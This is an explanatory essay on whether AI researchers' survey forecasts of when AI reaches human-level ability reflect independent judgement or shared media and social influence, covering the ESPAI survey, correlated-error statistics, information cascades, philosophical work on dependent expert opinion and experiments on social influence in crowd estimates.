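# Public and media influence on AI researchers' beliefs about AI timelines

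## AI timelines, expert surveys and what independence means

An AI timeline is a person's estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, given as a single date or as probabilities spread over many dates. Policy analysts and journalists often get these estimates from surveys of AI researchers. The longest-running survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among people who publish at leading AI venues.

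Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the summer 2022 survey, that date was 2060.

Between the two surveys, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, two open letters about the dangers of AI drew wide publicity, and governments began to discuss regulation. A researcher who gave an earlier date in 2023 might have done so after trying the new systems, reading about them in a newspaper, or hearing colleagues talk. The average of hundreds of answers is much more informative if each person weighed the evidence and came to their own view than if most of them absorbed the same mood, which would make it closer to one opinion counted many times. A shared mood could just as easily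 push dates later, for example after a season of articles about an AI bubble.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), still gave 2047 as the median from the most recent large expert survey. AI Impacts has since published the 2024 results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle ends with "sooner than we thought". Some specialist forecasters have shortened their timelines much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their forecast is for a different milestone, but it suggests that the 2047 date is now more useful as a case study in how researchers' views form than as a forecast.

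### From three answers to one date

ESPAI asks about human-level AI in two ways, and each respondent gets one of them at random. One question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. They are also told to consider what is feasible, not what companies will adopt, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

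The other question is about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 the combined answer for FAOL was 2116, about seventy years after the one for HLMI, though one would expect the two dates to be close. Grace and colleagues do not know why they differ so much, but the wording of the questions may explain some of the gap.

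To find respondents, the team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at the NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. It received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

Each respondent then gives three pairs of a number of years and a probability for the milestone. Half of them receive the probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and fill in the years. The other half receive the years (10, 20 and 40 years ahead, for HLMI) and fill in the probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) examined these raw answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Among people who filled in years for HLMI, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for a 50% chance and 50 years for a 90% chance.

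Three points do not make a full forecast, so the analysts fit a curve to each person's answers. They use a gamma distribution, a family of smooth curves with two adjustable parameters. Each fitted curve starts at zero today and climbs toward 100%, and its height in any year is that person's probability that the milestone will have arrived by then. Finally the analysts average the curves. If F₁(t), F₂(t) and so on are the probabilities that n respondents assign to arrival by year t, the aggregate forecast is

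F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n.

The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. For HLMI in 2023, n was 1,714. Nobody in particular said "2047".

The resulting date depends more on how the individual curves are combined than on the type of curve fitted. A curve with two parameters usually cannot pass through all three of a person's points, but Adamczewski found that a more flexible curve changes the aggregate very little. When he pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers and took the median probability in each year instead of the mean, he got an even chance by 2073. He says he has very little confidence that the median is the better choice. Both methods count each respondent once, whether that person worked out the answer alone or picked it up from a colleague.

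### Three ways to move an average

Several things can shift many researchers in the same direction at once. Shared evidence means facts that many of them see at the same time, such as what a new model can do. Social influence is a change in someone's estimate that comes from learning what others think or say, beyond any new facts they pass on. Selection is a change in the sort of person who enters the field or answers the survey.

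An example shows how hard they are to tell apart. Suppose a survey asks three respondents, Ana, Ben and Chloe, for the probability of HLMI by 2050. Ana says 20%, Ben 40% and Chloe 60%, an average of 40%. A year later the survey runs again and the answers are 40%, 60% and 80%, an average of 60%.

Perhaps all three were responding to shared evidence. For example, a company might have released a model that could do things they had all thought were ten years away, and each raised their estimate by 20 points after testing it separately.

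Or perhaps no such model came out, and all three instead read the same magazine profile of a confident executive who expects HLMI within the decade. Social influence then raised each of their estimates by 20 points, because the profile made their old ones seem too cautious even though it contained no facts they did not already know.

The answers could also differ because of selection, even if nobody changed their mind. Perhaps Ana, who had said 20%, was busy and ignored the second survey. Dev, who had recently moved into AI because he expected HLMI soon, answered instead and said 80%. Ben and Chloe repeated their 40% and 60%.

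The average rises by the same amount in every version, as does each figure in the data file. The average would also fall by the same amount whether the cause was a disappointing model, a magazine feature about a bubble or the departure of the enthusiasts. A survey that records only the answers cannot show which cause was responsible, but the cause affects what a reader should learn from the change. The higher average reflects something about AI if it followed the model release, one executive's opinion counted three times if it followed the magazine profile, and only who happened to reply if it followed Dev's arrival.

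In real cases, knowledge, the influence of colleagues and self-selection are mixed together. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared staff at the AI company Anthropic with US adults in general. It found that 91% of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of the public. Staff may simply know more, since they work with the technology every day. The same survey offers some support for this, as 59% of staff said that AI cuts the time a suitable task takes to a quarter or less, against 26% of the US adults who use AI at work. But staff also spend their days among colleagues who expect fast progress, and people who expected slow progress had less reason to apply for the job. The survey results are consistent with all three explanations.

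A press article can also combine evidence with influence, which makes the two hard to tell apart. A researcher who learns from a newspaper that a model has passed a difficult exam has received evidence, even though a journalist delivered it. If the article's excited tone shifts the researcher's timeline further than the exam result warrants, the extra shift is influence.

### What the survey's checks can catch

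Selection is the easiest of the three to look for. To keep people's opinions from affecting whether they responded, the ESPAI team described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress", offered $50, and sent at least four reminders. The team also checked for selection by looking up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee.

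Most of these traits had no significant link to when a respondent expected HLMI, but region did. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI eleven years earlier than the rest, and researchers in Asia were somewhat less likely to answer, so the published date may be slightly too late. The respondents do not seem to have been mainly people with an agenda, since only 7.6% said they had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive.

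The 2023 survey also added four venues to the two used in 2022. This change in the sample does not seem to have shifted the HLMI forecast, since respondents from the original venues and the new ones gave dates only about three months apart.

These checks compare respondents with other published AI researchers, so they cannot show whether the field as a whole attracts people who expect AI to succeed. A partial test is whether newcomers, who joined while enthusiasm was high, give earlier dates than veterans. Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of time in the field on HLMI forecasts. This is only weak evidence against such selection, because the groups they compared had 36 to 65 people each, too few to rule out a gap of several years.

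### Agreement, disagreement and independent errors

Agreement among researchers is not by itself a sign of herding. If a hundred students each measure the boiling point of water, they will get nearly the same number without copying, because they are all measuring the same thing. Researchers who track the truth well will also agree, and will change their minds at about the same time when the facts change.

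Disagreement isn't a reliable sign of independence either. In the invented example, the magazine profile moved everyone's answer, yet the answers were 40 points apart both before and after it. The actual survey shows this pattern on a larger scale. Pooling tasks and occupations, Adamczewski found that the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%. The 2023 aggregate had a narrower margin of error than the 2022 one, but Grace and colleagues attributed this to the larger sample, not to converging views. A common influence on widely scattered opinions would produce this pattern, and so would common evidence.

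The value of an average forecast depends on whether the experts' errors are independent, meaning that knowing one expert's error doesn't help you predict another's. If the errors are independent and as likely to be early as late, they tend to cancel out, so the average of a large group can be close to the truth even if most of its members are far off.

People can make the same error without consulting each other. If a hundred students use thermometers from a faulty batch that reads two degrees high, they will all be wrong by the same two degrees, and adding another hundred students with those thermometers would not help. For AI researchers' errors to be independent, those who look at the same model would have to misjudge it in unrelated ways, and none could rely on anyone else's estimate. Whatever drew them to the field or the survey would have to be unrelated to the direction of their errors,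 and they would have to misread the survey question in unrelated ways. None of these conditions can fully hold in a field whose members try the same models, read the same papers and attend the same conferences, but one can hope to learn how strongly their errors are correlated.

The two surveys suggest that respondents shared some of their error. HLMI can first become feasible at only one time, if ever, so if 2060 (from the 2022 survey) and 2047 (from the 2023 survey) are read as rough estimates of that time, at least one is off by six and a half years or more. Independent errors that leaned neither way would largely have canceled out among the 461 people who answered in 2022 and the 1,714 who answered in 2023, so a good part of the error in at least one of those years was common to the group. The shared error may have an innocent explanation. Perhaps nobody in the summer of 2022 could have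 known what the next year would bring, and good forecasters should revise their forecasts on new evidence. The shared error is therefore weak evidence about whether the press or colleagues contributed to it.

Shared errors can also be underestimates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress and found that AI experts had mostly expected too little. Superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting world events) and the general public had expected even less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, and they did so only slightly.

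Writers on AI timelines can use the word "independent" loosely. Sarma and colleagues describe expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as independent methods, and regard the move toward earlier dates as a stronger signal because it appears in all of them. Later in the report, they note that forecasting communities and AI companies share social networks and incentives, "which can lead to correlated errors". This weakens their earlier argument, because methods that look different can share a mistake if the people behind them read one another's forecasts.

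### Two views of what such a survey is for

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that respondents to the AI Impacts survey are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and that specialists have often predicted badly. Still, they argue, researchers know the technology and have watched how it progresses, which puts them "among the best-positioned to make informative educated guesses". AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey adds that any decision to rush or regulate a technology already rests on a guess about the future. Where no trustworthy model exists, it argues, the stated guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is deciding. On this view, the survey's numbers are rough estimates that should prompt closer analysis.

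In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (2026) object that ESPAI treats its respondents "as possessing privileged access to relevant knowledge" and then asks them to predict. In their view, this reveals very little about how uncertain and divided researchers are, and leaves no room for people who would frame the matter differently. They also cite work in the sociology of technology suggesting that those closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step away. They would rather ask scientists to reflect on their own field. In their own survey, they asked researchers whether they agreed or disagreed with a set of statements and, in an open question, what worried them most. Among respondents, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither.

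Each side has criticized the other's methods. AI Impacts compares its own 15% response rate with 4% for the London survey, but O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. The two London figures differ mostly because of which responses they count. The London team emailed 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 started the survey (7.6%), and the final analysis kept 4,260 responses (about 4%). ESPAI's 15% counts everyone who answered at least one question and excludes dead email addresses. By any of these counts, ESPAI got responses from a larger share of the people it contacted.

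The complaint about hidden disagreement is fair when applied to the 2047 figure but less fair to the paper behind it, which plots a sample of individual curves and stresses how much they differ. Adamczewski wants future reports to show the range of opinion prominently and avoid reducing the results to a single year. The London format has a different drawback, since nobody can later check the view that AGI is "inevitable" against events as they could a predicted date.

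The objection about privileged knowledge is harder to answer and bears directly on independence. Grace and colleagues note that averages of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate, but leave open how far this applies to their own. Averaging works best if each researcher contributes some knowledge of their own, such as a sense of how fast robotics or translation has been progressing. If O'Donovan and colleagues are right that researchers have no special insight into timing, respondents who must still give a year will probably draw on the same sources as everyone else, namely the latest model, the news and what colleagues are saying.

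## How shared influence weakens an average of many experts

Averaging cannot remove an error that every expert shares. A short calculation shows that even when respondents share only a small part of their error, that part can undo most of the benefit of a large sample.

### Shared and private error

Suppose n experts each name a year for the arrival of HLMI. An expert's error is the year they name minus the year in which HLMI really arrives, and it has two parts:

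error of expert i = c + pᵢ.

The shared part, c, is the same for everyone. It might come from a test result they all misread, from the tone of press coverage or from an ambiguity in the question. The private part, pᵢ, is unrelated to anyone else's. Assume also that the experts are equally reliable and that neither part is more likely to make a forecast too early than too late.

Let s be the standard deviation of an expert's total error, which measures how large these errors typically are. Its square, s², is the variance, and the variances of unrelated parts add. The error correlation r is then the fraction of the variance that comes from the shared part. If r is 0.1, the shared part contributes 0.1s² and the private part 0.9s².

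Since the shared part appears in every answer, it passes into the average whole. The private parts point in different directions and largely cancel, which divides their variance by n. Adding the two gives

variance of the average = rs² + (1 − r)s²/n = s²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n.

With independent errors, r is zero and the variance is just s²/n. The effective number of experts is the number with independent errors whose average would be exactly as precise as the one in hand. Setting s² divided by that number equal to the variance above gives

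effective number = n/[1 + (n − 1)r].

As n grows, this number approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. If r is 0.1, no survey can be more precise than an average of ten independent experts. The formula doesn't depend on the direction of the shared error, so shared gloom reduces precision as much as shared enthusiasm does.

When the correlation differs between pairs of experts, the formula still works with the average over all pairs. Suppose 1,714 researchers are split into 20 equally large camps, with identical errors within each camp and independent errors between camps. Most pairs of researchers would be independent, and the average correlation would be only about 0.05. Yet the survey would be only as informative as 20 independent experts.

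### What this could mean for the 2023 survey

The table below applies the formula to the 1,714 HLMI answers in the 2023 survey, assuming that each answer's total error has a standard deviation of 20 years. The last column gives the standard error, which is the typical distance between the average date and the true date.

| Error correlation (r) | Effective number of experts | Standard error of the average |
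|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,714 | 0.5 years |
| 0.01 | 95 | 2.1 years |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 years |
| 0.3 | 3 | 11.0 years |

A correlation of 0.01 would be very hard to notice in conversation with any two researchers, but it would reduce the survey's effective number of respondents to about a twentieth of the actual number. At 0.1, the first hundred respondents give an effective number of 9.2, and the other 1,614 raise it only to 9.9. Recruiting another 1,714 people would add almost nothing, but halving the correlation to 0.05, for example by finding respondents who rely on different sources, would double the effective number to about 20.

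Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this problem more generally, especially for errors that jointly follow a bell curve. They showed that a set of dependent sources carries only as much information as some smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on its precision "tend to be remarkably low". The value of each additional source can shrink rapidly, and even an unlimited number may leave a decision-maker well short of certainty.

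The figures in the table are only illustrative, because the 20 years is a round number, nobody knows r, and ESPAI averages probability curves rather than dates. The combined curve for 2023 gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Its width includes disagreement among respondents, so it would stay about as wide if twice as many people answered, and a reader who uses the whole curve will not mistake a large sample for near-certainty. However, a shared error still moves the curve, and the headline year with it, earlier or later.

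Other ways of merging experts' curves count each new expert as fresh evidence, so the combined curve narrows as the panel grows. These methods need some estimate of how dependent the experts are, or their results will be far too confident. Robert Winkler's 1981 paper *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* develops a method of this kind.

### Why the answers cannot reveal the correlation

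The answers to a single survey question are not enough to work out r. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe answer 2040, 2050 and 2060. If HLMI arrives in 2050, Ana was ten years too early, Chloe was ten years too late, and the three had no shared error. If it arrives in 2070, all three were too early, by 20 years on average. The answers are the same in both cases, so nobody could tell which case is real until HLMI arrives.

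The same holds for 1,714 answers. A shared error moves every answer by the same amount, so the spread of the answers reflects only the private part of the error. If the standard deviation of the answers is 19 years, the experts could have a total error of 19 years and a correlation of zero, which gives the average a standard error of about half a year. They could also have a total error of 20 years and a correlation of 0.1, which gives a standard error of 6 years, or a total error of 27 years and a correlation of 0.5, which gives a standard error of 19 years. More respondents would make the estimate of the spread more precise, but they would not help to choose among these explanations.

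The 95% confidence band that Grace and colleagues drew around their combined forecast covers sampling error, meaning how far the result might have moved if other researchers from the same field had answered. The larger sample in 2023 cut sampling error roughly in half, which narrowed the band. But if r were 0.1 and the total error 20 years, the full standard error would have fallen only from 6.4 years to 6.3. The band measures uncertainty about what AI researchers think, so a reader who takes it as a margin of error for the arrival of HLMI will be much too confident.

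An experiment inside a survey can reveal some of the shared error. ESPAI randomly assigns respondents to one of two answer formats, so the two groups should be about equally knowledgeable. In 2023, the group that answered in years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the group that answered in probabilities put it 34 years away. The 2016 and 2022 surveys found a difference in the same direction, so chance is unlikely to explain it. If both figures are estimates of the same date, at least one group's average was off by at least eight and a half years. But this comparison detects only the error caused by the answer format. Measuring the influence of the press in the same way would require randomly assigning researchers to read different newspapers.

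Past forecasts whose outcome is now known offer another way to estimate shared error, since one can subtract the truth from each answer.

### How sensible people can end up copying

Experts' errors can become correlated even when each expert starts with good information of their own. In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published models of how this happens. In an information cascade, people choose one after another, seeing what earlier people chose but not what they knew. At some point it becomes reasonable for each newcomer to ignore their own information and copy the others.

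In a simple model, researchers take turns saying publicly whether HLMI will arrive before or after 2050. Both are equally likely at the outset. Each researcher has one private clue, such as an unpublished result from their own lab, with a 70% chance of pointing to the right answer. A researcher who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes with their own clue.

1. The first researcher's clue points to "before", so she says "before".
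2. The second researcher's clue also points to "before", and he says so too. (If it had pointed to "after", the two clues would have balanced, and he would have said "after".)
3. The third researcher's clue points to "after". She can work out that the first two speakers both had clues for "before", which makes two clues against her one, so she says "before".
4. The fourth researcher knows that the third would have said "before" whatever her clue was, and so learns nothing from her. He is in the same position as she was, and he also says "before".

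Everyone after them does the same. A hundred researchers may end up saying "before" because of two clues, even if most of the other 98 have clues that point to "after". If the first two clues had pointed to "after", the group would have settled on that answer just as firmly.

The first two clues are both wrong 9% of the time and both right 49% of the time. In the remaining cases they cancel out, and the next two speakers start over. The group therefore has a 9/(9 + 49), or about 16%, chance of ending up agreed on the wrong answer, no matter how long the line is. If 101 researchers instead wrote down their clues in secret and took a majority vote, they would be wrong less than once in 10,000 tries.

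Joining the cascade is reasonable for each researcher, since one who joins is right about 84% of the time, compared with 70% for one who relies on a single clue. But anyone who later counts the answers as if each contained a separate clue will overestimate the evidence behind them. Olin Business School's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019) describes a similar trade-off on Estimize, a website where people forecast company earnings. Seeing other users' estimates made individual forecasts more accurate but the average less accurate.

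The model does not fit a survey of AI researchers exactly. ESPAI respondents fill in a form alone, so any copying would have to happen earlier, in the conversations and articles through which they formed their views. They also give numbers, which can convey more information than a yes or no. Someone who has heard "2045" all year but has a private reason to expect slower progress can answer 2048, so the average still reflects some of that private information. Public talk about AI is often less precise. A researcher who hears only that colleagues think AGI is "close" or "hype" has little more information than the speakers in the example.

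Cascades are also fragile. Bikhchandani and his co-authors pointed out that a modest piece of public news can overturn a cascade because people can tell how little evidence supports it. A field in a cascade could therefore shift its forecasts to much earlier or later dates after an event that, by itself, justified only a small change.

### Does a follower's agreement count?

When many experts agree, outsiders usually cannot tell who has copied whom. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. He argues that an outsider who has already taken the guru's opinion into account should not be swayed at all by the followers, even though they are right exactly as often as the guru is.

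His proof uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Let H be a claim, such as "HLMI will arrive by 2050". When an outsider learns that expert X believes H, the outsider should multiply the odds of H by

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false).

When the outsider then learns that a second expert, Y, believes H too, the odds should change again by a factor of

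P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false).

For example, suppose X would believe H 80% of the time if H were true and 20% of the time if H were false. The first factor is then 4, and an outsider who began with even odds should give H a probability of 80%. If Y is just as reliable and independent of X, the second factor is also 4, and the probability rises to 94%. If Y blindly follows X, Y always agrees with X whether or not H is true, so the second factor is 1 and the probability stays at 80%.

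This can happen even if Y doesn't always copy X. Suppose Y agrees with X 40% of the time, whether X is right or wrong. The factor is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement adds something only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

Goldman sees two ways Y could meet this condition. Y might reach the conclusion by a separate route, such as running a different experiment. Or Y might check X's reasons for flaws that X had overlooked, and agree only after finding none. A small group of experts who do this can deserve more weight than a large group of followers.

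Another philosopher, John Pollock, suggested to Goldman that outsiders may presume experts are independent unless there is evidence otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because two people in the same field have very often been influenced by the same third expert or group of experts, even if neither has influenced the other. This seems clearly true of AI researchers.

David Coady disagreed with Goldman in *When experts disagree* (2006). He accepts that simply counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that a dependent opinion can add something and that Goldman's proof relies on an assumption he isn't entitled to make. Jennifer Lackey made a similar argument in 2013. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains it using a student who copies a neighbor's answer in a logic exam. If the student first checks the neighbor's reasoning, the copied answer clearly adds something, as Goldman would agree. But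 Lackey argues that it adds something even if the student checks only that the neighbor is good at logic, because it gives an onlooker who is unsure of the neighbor's ability evidence that someone else thought well of it.

This is a good reply, and it applies directly to AI timelines, where many people may adopt a date because they trust the person who gave it. We can also estimate roughly how much evidence such trust provides. Suppose a forecaster says that HLMI will arrive by 2050, and an outsider thinks it equally likely that this forecaster is good (right 90% of the time) or no better than a coin toss. The forecast then has a 70% chance of being right. Suppose a researcher then looks into the forecaster's record and adopts the forecast. If researchers like this one follow 80% of good forecasters and 40% of bad ones, the chance that the forecaster is good rises to two-thirds, and the chance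 that the forecast is right rises to 77%. If a second researcher investigates separately and also adopts the forecast, its chance of being right rises to 82%.

The figure can never pass 90%, however many careful followers join in, because they provide evidence only about the forecaster, not about HLMI. If they all admire the forecaster for the same reason, such as one correct prediction that everyone remembers, extra followers stop helping far sooner.

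Barnett accepts that critical followers add something, but defends the older principle for opinions that are completely dependent. In his main example, people's opinions are dependent because they use the same method, not because they copy one another. Dawn tells the sex of chickens by how they move their heads, while millions of other people go by how chickens strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and everyone applies their method correctly. If Dawn judges a chicken to be female and the millions judge it to be male, an onlooker should consider the two equally likely, because the millions of judgments amount to a single use of one method.

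Barnett concludes that the value of a second opinion depends on whether one could have predicted it from the first. If one could have predicted it with certainty, it adds nothing. By this test, a thousand researchers who all extended the same chart of computing power to the same threshold would count as one, even if they had never met or read one another.

### Asking people to predict each other's answers

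Palley (2016) notes in *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared* that the plain average is the best way to combine forecasters' answers when their sources are independent and equally good. When forecasters share information, the average counts it many times over. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, Palley and Soll proposed correcting for this by asking respondents one additional question: what they think the average of everyone else's estimates will be.

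In an invented example of how the correction works, every researcher in a group has read the same report, which suggests that HLMI will arrive in 2040. Each also has private knowledge that differs from person to person. Estimates based on this private knowledge alone would average 2060, which is the right answer.

1. The researchers give equal weight to the report and to their private knowledge, so their own estimates average 2050. The report has pulled the group ten years too early.
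2. To guess what the others will say, each researcher reasons that they have read the report too. Nobody can see the others' private knowledge, so each takes their own estimate as the best guide to it. The guesses therefore fall, on average, halfway between 2040 and 2050, at 2045.
3. The gap between the average estimate (2050) and the average guess (2045) shows which way the private knowledge points. It points later, so the analyst moves the average later.

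How far to move depends on what share of the respondents have private knowledge, p, and how much weight they give it, w. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, gives Palley and Soll's formula for a large group:

corrected estimate = average estimate + (average estimate − average guess)/(p × w).

Here p is 1 and w is one half, so the analyst adds the five-year gap twice and gets 2060. In practice nobody knows p or w. Palley and Soll's cautious version, the minimal pivot, adds the gap once and would give 2055. Rilling recommends adding it twice. He proves that this is the largest fixed correction whose expected squared error never exceeds that of the plain average, provided the model holds and the group is large.

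Rilling's version had a smaller error than the plain average in data from each of twelve experiments. When people guessed the calories in pictured meals, the typical error fell from 419 to 382 calories. When each person saw some shared and some private tosses of a biased coin, it fell from 7.5 to 5.3 percentage points. The gain was smaller, and not statistically significant, when the better-informed participants had all seen the same additional tosses. The gain could be similarly limited for AI researchers if those with inside knowledge mostly work at a few companies and have seen the same unreleased models.

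A more serious difficulty is that the method works only if people recognize what they share. In the example, the researchers knew that everyone had read the report, so they allowed for it when they guessed the others' answers. Suppose instead that a year of excited press coverage has shifted each researcher's estimate ten years too early, to 2050, and each believes that date comes entirely from their own experience. They will then expect others with similar experience to say about 2050 too. The average estimate will match the average guess about others' answers, so the method will correct nothing.

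Palley and Soll found signs of this problem in their coin experiment. Participants' estimates and their guesses about others' estimates both leaned toward 50%, perhaps because some participants already believed that coins are fair. As a result, the correction tended to help more with coins that were close to fair than with heavily biased ones.

Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published a related method in 2017 for questions with a fixed set of possible answers. It selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted. McCoy explains it in *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd* (2018) with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know Philadelphia as a large and historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg.

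In this method, each person answers the question and predicts what percentage of people will say yes. McCoy supposes that 90% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, but only 60% if it were not, since some people would then know the true capital. Respondents have a sense of both figures but do not know which situation they are in, so their predictions fall in between, at perhaps 80% on average. Only 60% actually say yes, so "no" is more popular than predicted, and it is the right answer. If Philadelphia had been the capital, 90% would have said yes, and "yes" would have been more popular than predicted.

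Asking people how confident they are would not achieve the same thing. McCoy constructs two questions, one with the right answer yes and the other no, on which ideal reasoners would give the same votes with the same confidence. No formula that uses only votes and confidence could get both right. The predictions about other people supply the missing information.

In tests on state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote, according to MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*. Art professionals tended to guess too low when they did not recognize a work, and a majority vote made this bias worse. The economist Aurélien Baillon, who was not involved in the research, pointed out that if respondents have no idea what others think and predict an even split, the surprisingly popular answer is just the majority's answer.

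A survey could apply this method to AI timelines by asking researchers whether HLMI will arrive by 2050 and what percentage of researchers will say yes. If 60% said yes, the method would favor "no" if the average prediction was 75%, and "yes" if it was 45%. It could therefore correct for excessive enthusiasm or doubt. Nobody can apply either method to the 2023 answers, because the HLMI question asked respondents only for their own forecasts.

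It is uncertain whether the methods would help. McCoy's method is meant for questions that some members of a group have enough information to answer, not for questions where everyone lacks a critical fact or the future is too uncertain. Some people know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, but perhaps nobody yet knows enough to say when HLMI will arrive. In the experiment closest to real forecasting among those Rilling analyzed, people predicted the winners of college basketball games. His correction reduced the error by about 3% in one round of the tournament and by less than 1% in another.

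## Experiments in which people see others' estimates

Nobody can yet measure how correlated AI researchers' errors about timelines are, but experimenters can cause correlated errors in other groups. They show only some participants what others have guessed, then compare both groups' answers with the truth. Most of these experiments use questions with known answers, such as how many candies are in a jar.

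### Students in Zurich

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with 144 students at ETH Zurich. In groups of 12, the students sat in isolated cubicles and answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the country had registered in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for every estimate within 40% of the truth, with more for closer ones. Between rounds, they saw none of the others' answers on two of the questions, the group's average from the previous round on another two, and all 12 answers on the remaining two.

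When students saw the others' answers, their estimates moved much closer together, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The truth also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's answers. If 12 answers are sorted from lowest to highest, the group brackets the truth best when the truth lies between the sixth and the seventh. After students saw others' answers, the truth lay about one place further from the middle. Their confidence still rose more than it did on the questions they answered alone.

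A few very high guesses complicate these results. The true number of murders was 198 and the median first guess was 170, but the plain average was 838. Lorenz and colleagues therefore judged each group by its geometric mean, which limits the effect of such guesses and was 174 on this question. The students, however, saw the plain average. Since most guesses were too low and the average was too high, this feedback tended to raise guesses toward the true number, which may be why the group's error fell slightly when students saw averages. On other questions, the same feedback could have moved guesses away from the correct answer.

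Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, objected that seeing others' estimates had made individual students more accurate. They had also earned more, so perhaps they were right to feel more confident.

Rauhut (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, answered for the Zurich team that an improvement in individual accuracy was only to be expected. It follows from an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

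(error of the average)² = average squared error of individuals − diversity.

Diversity here means the average squared distance between the estimates and their average. If the group's error stays the same while diversity falls, the average squared error of the individual estimates must fall too.

Rauhut also pointed out that the students learned their rewards only after they had stated their confidence. This is a weak defense, because a student can reasonably expect to do better by moving toward the average of 12 people, even before seeing any results. The stronger argument in the reply is that someone who consults a confident panel with a range of opinions will tend to assume that the truth lies somewhere in the middle of the range, and this assumption became less safe once the panel's members had seen one another's answers. Farrell and the Zurich team can both be right, because each student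 had grounds for more confidence in their own answer even though an outsider had grounds for less confidence in the group's range.

In *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, participants followed others' estimates substantially more when they saw the average than when they saw the separate estimates. If AI researchers react the same way, a single summary date such as 2047 will influence them more than a chart showing the spread of their colleagues' estimates.

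### Even networks and stars

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, got a more hopeful result by controlling who saw whose answers. People recruited online had one minute to estimate a quantity from a picture, such as the calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. They were then shown their contacts' average answer twice, and could revise their own each time. More accurate answers earned more money.

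In each of 13 trials, one group of 40 people formed an even network, in which everyone had four contacts. Another 40 formed a star, in which one randomly chosen person was the only contact of the other 39. Separate control groups revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

In the even networks, the spread of the answers fell by 43%, but the group average became more accurate in 12 of the 13 trials. In a dissertation also called *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, Becker (2018) reported that the group average's error fell by 10% and individual errors fell by 23%. The control groups' averages did not improve significantly, so a second chance to think does not explain the gain.

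A better explanation is that people with good first guesses revised them less. Suppose a jar holds 100 candies, and Ana guesses 110, Ben 140 and Chloe 170, an average of 140. Each then sees the average of the other two guesses, which is 155 for Ana, 140 for Ben and 125 for Chloe. If all three move halfway toward the number they see, their average stays at 140. But if Ana moves only a fifth of the way, to 119, and Chloe moves four-fifths of the way, to 134, the average falls to 131, because Ana's better guess now counts for more. This can happen without anyone telling the group whose guess is better.

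In the real data, people with smaller errors did make smaller revisions, partly because accurate people often start close to their contacts' average and have little reason to move. But Becker still found the pattern after adjusting for how far people started from that average. Among the even networks, those with the strongest pattern improved the most.

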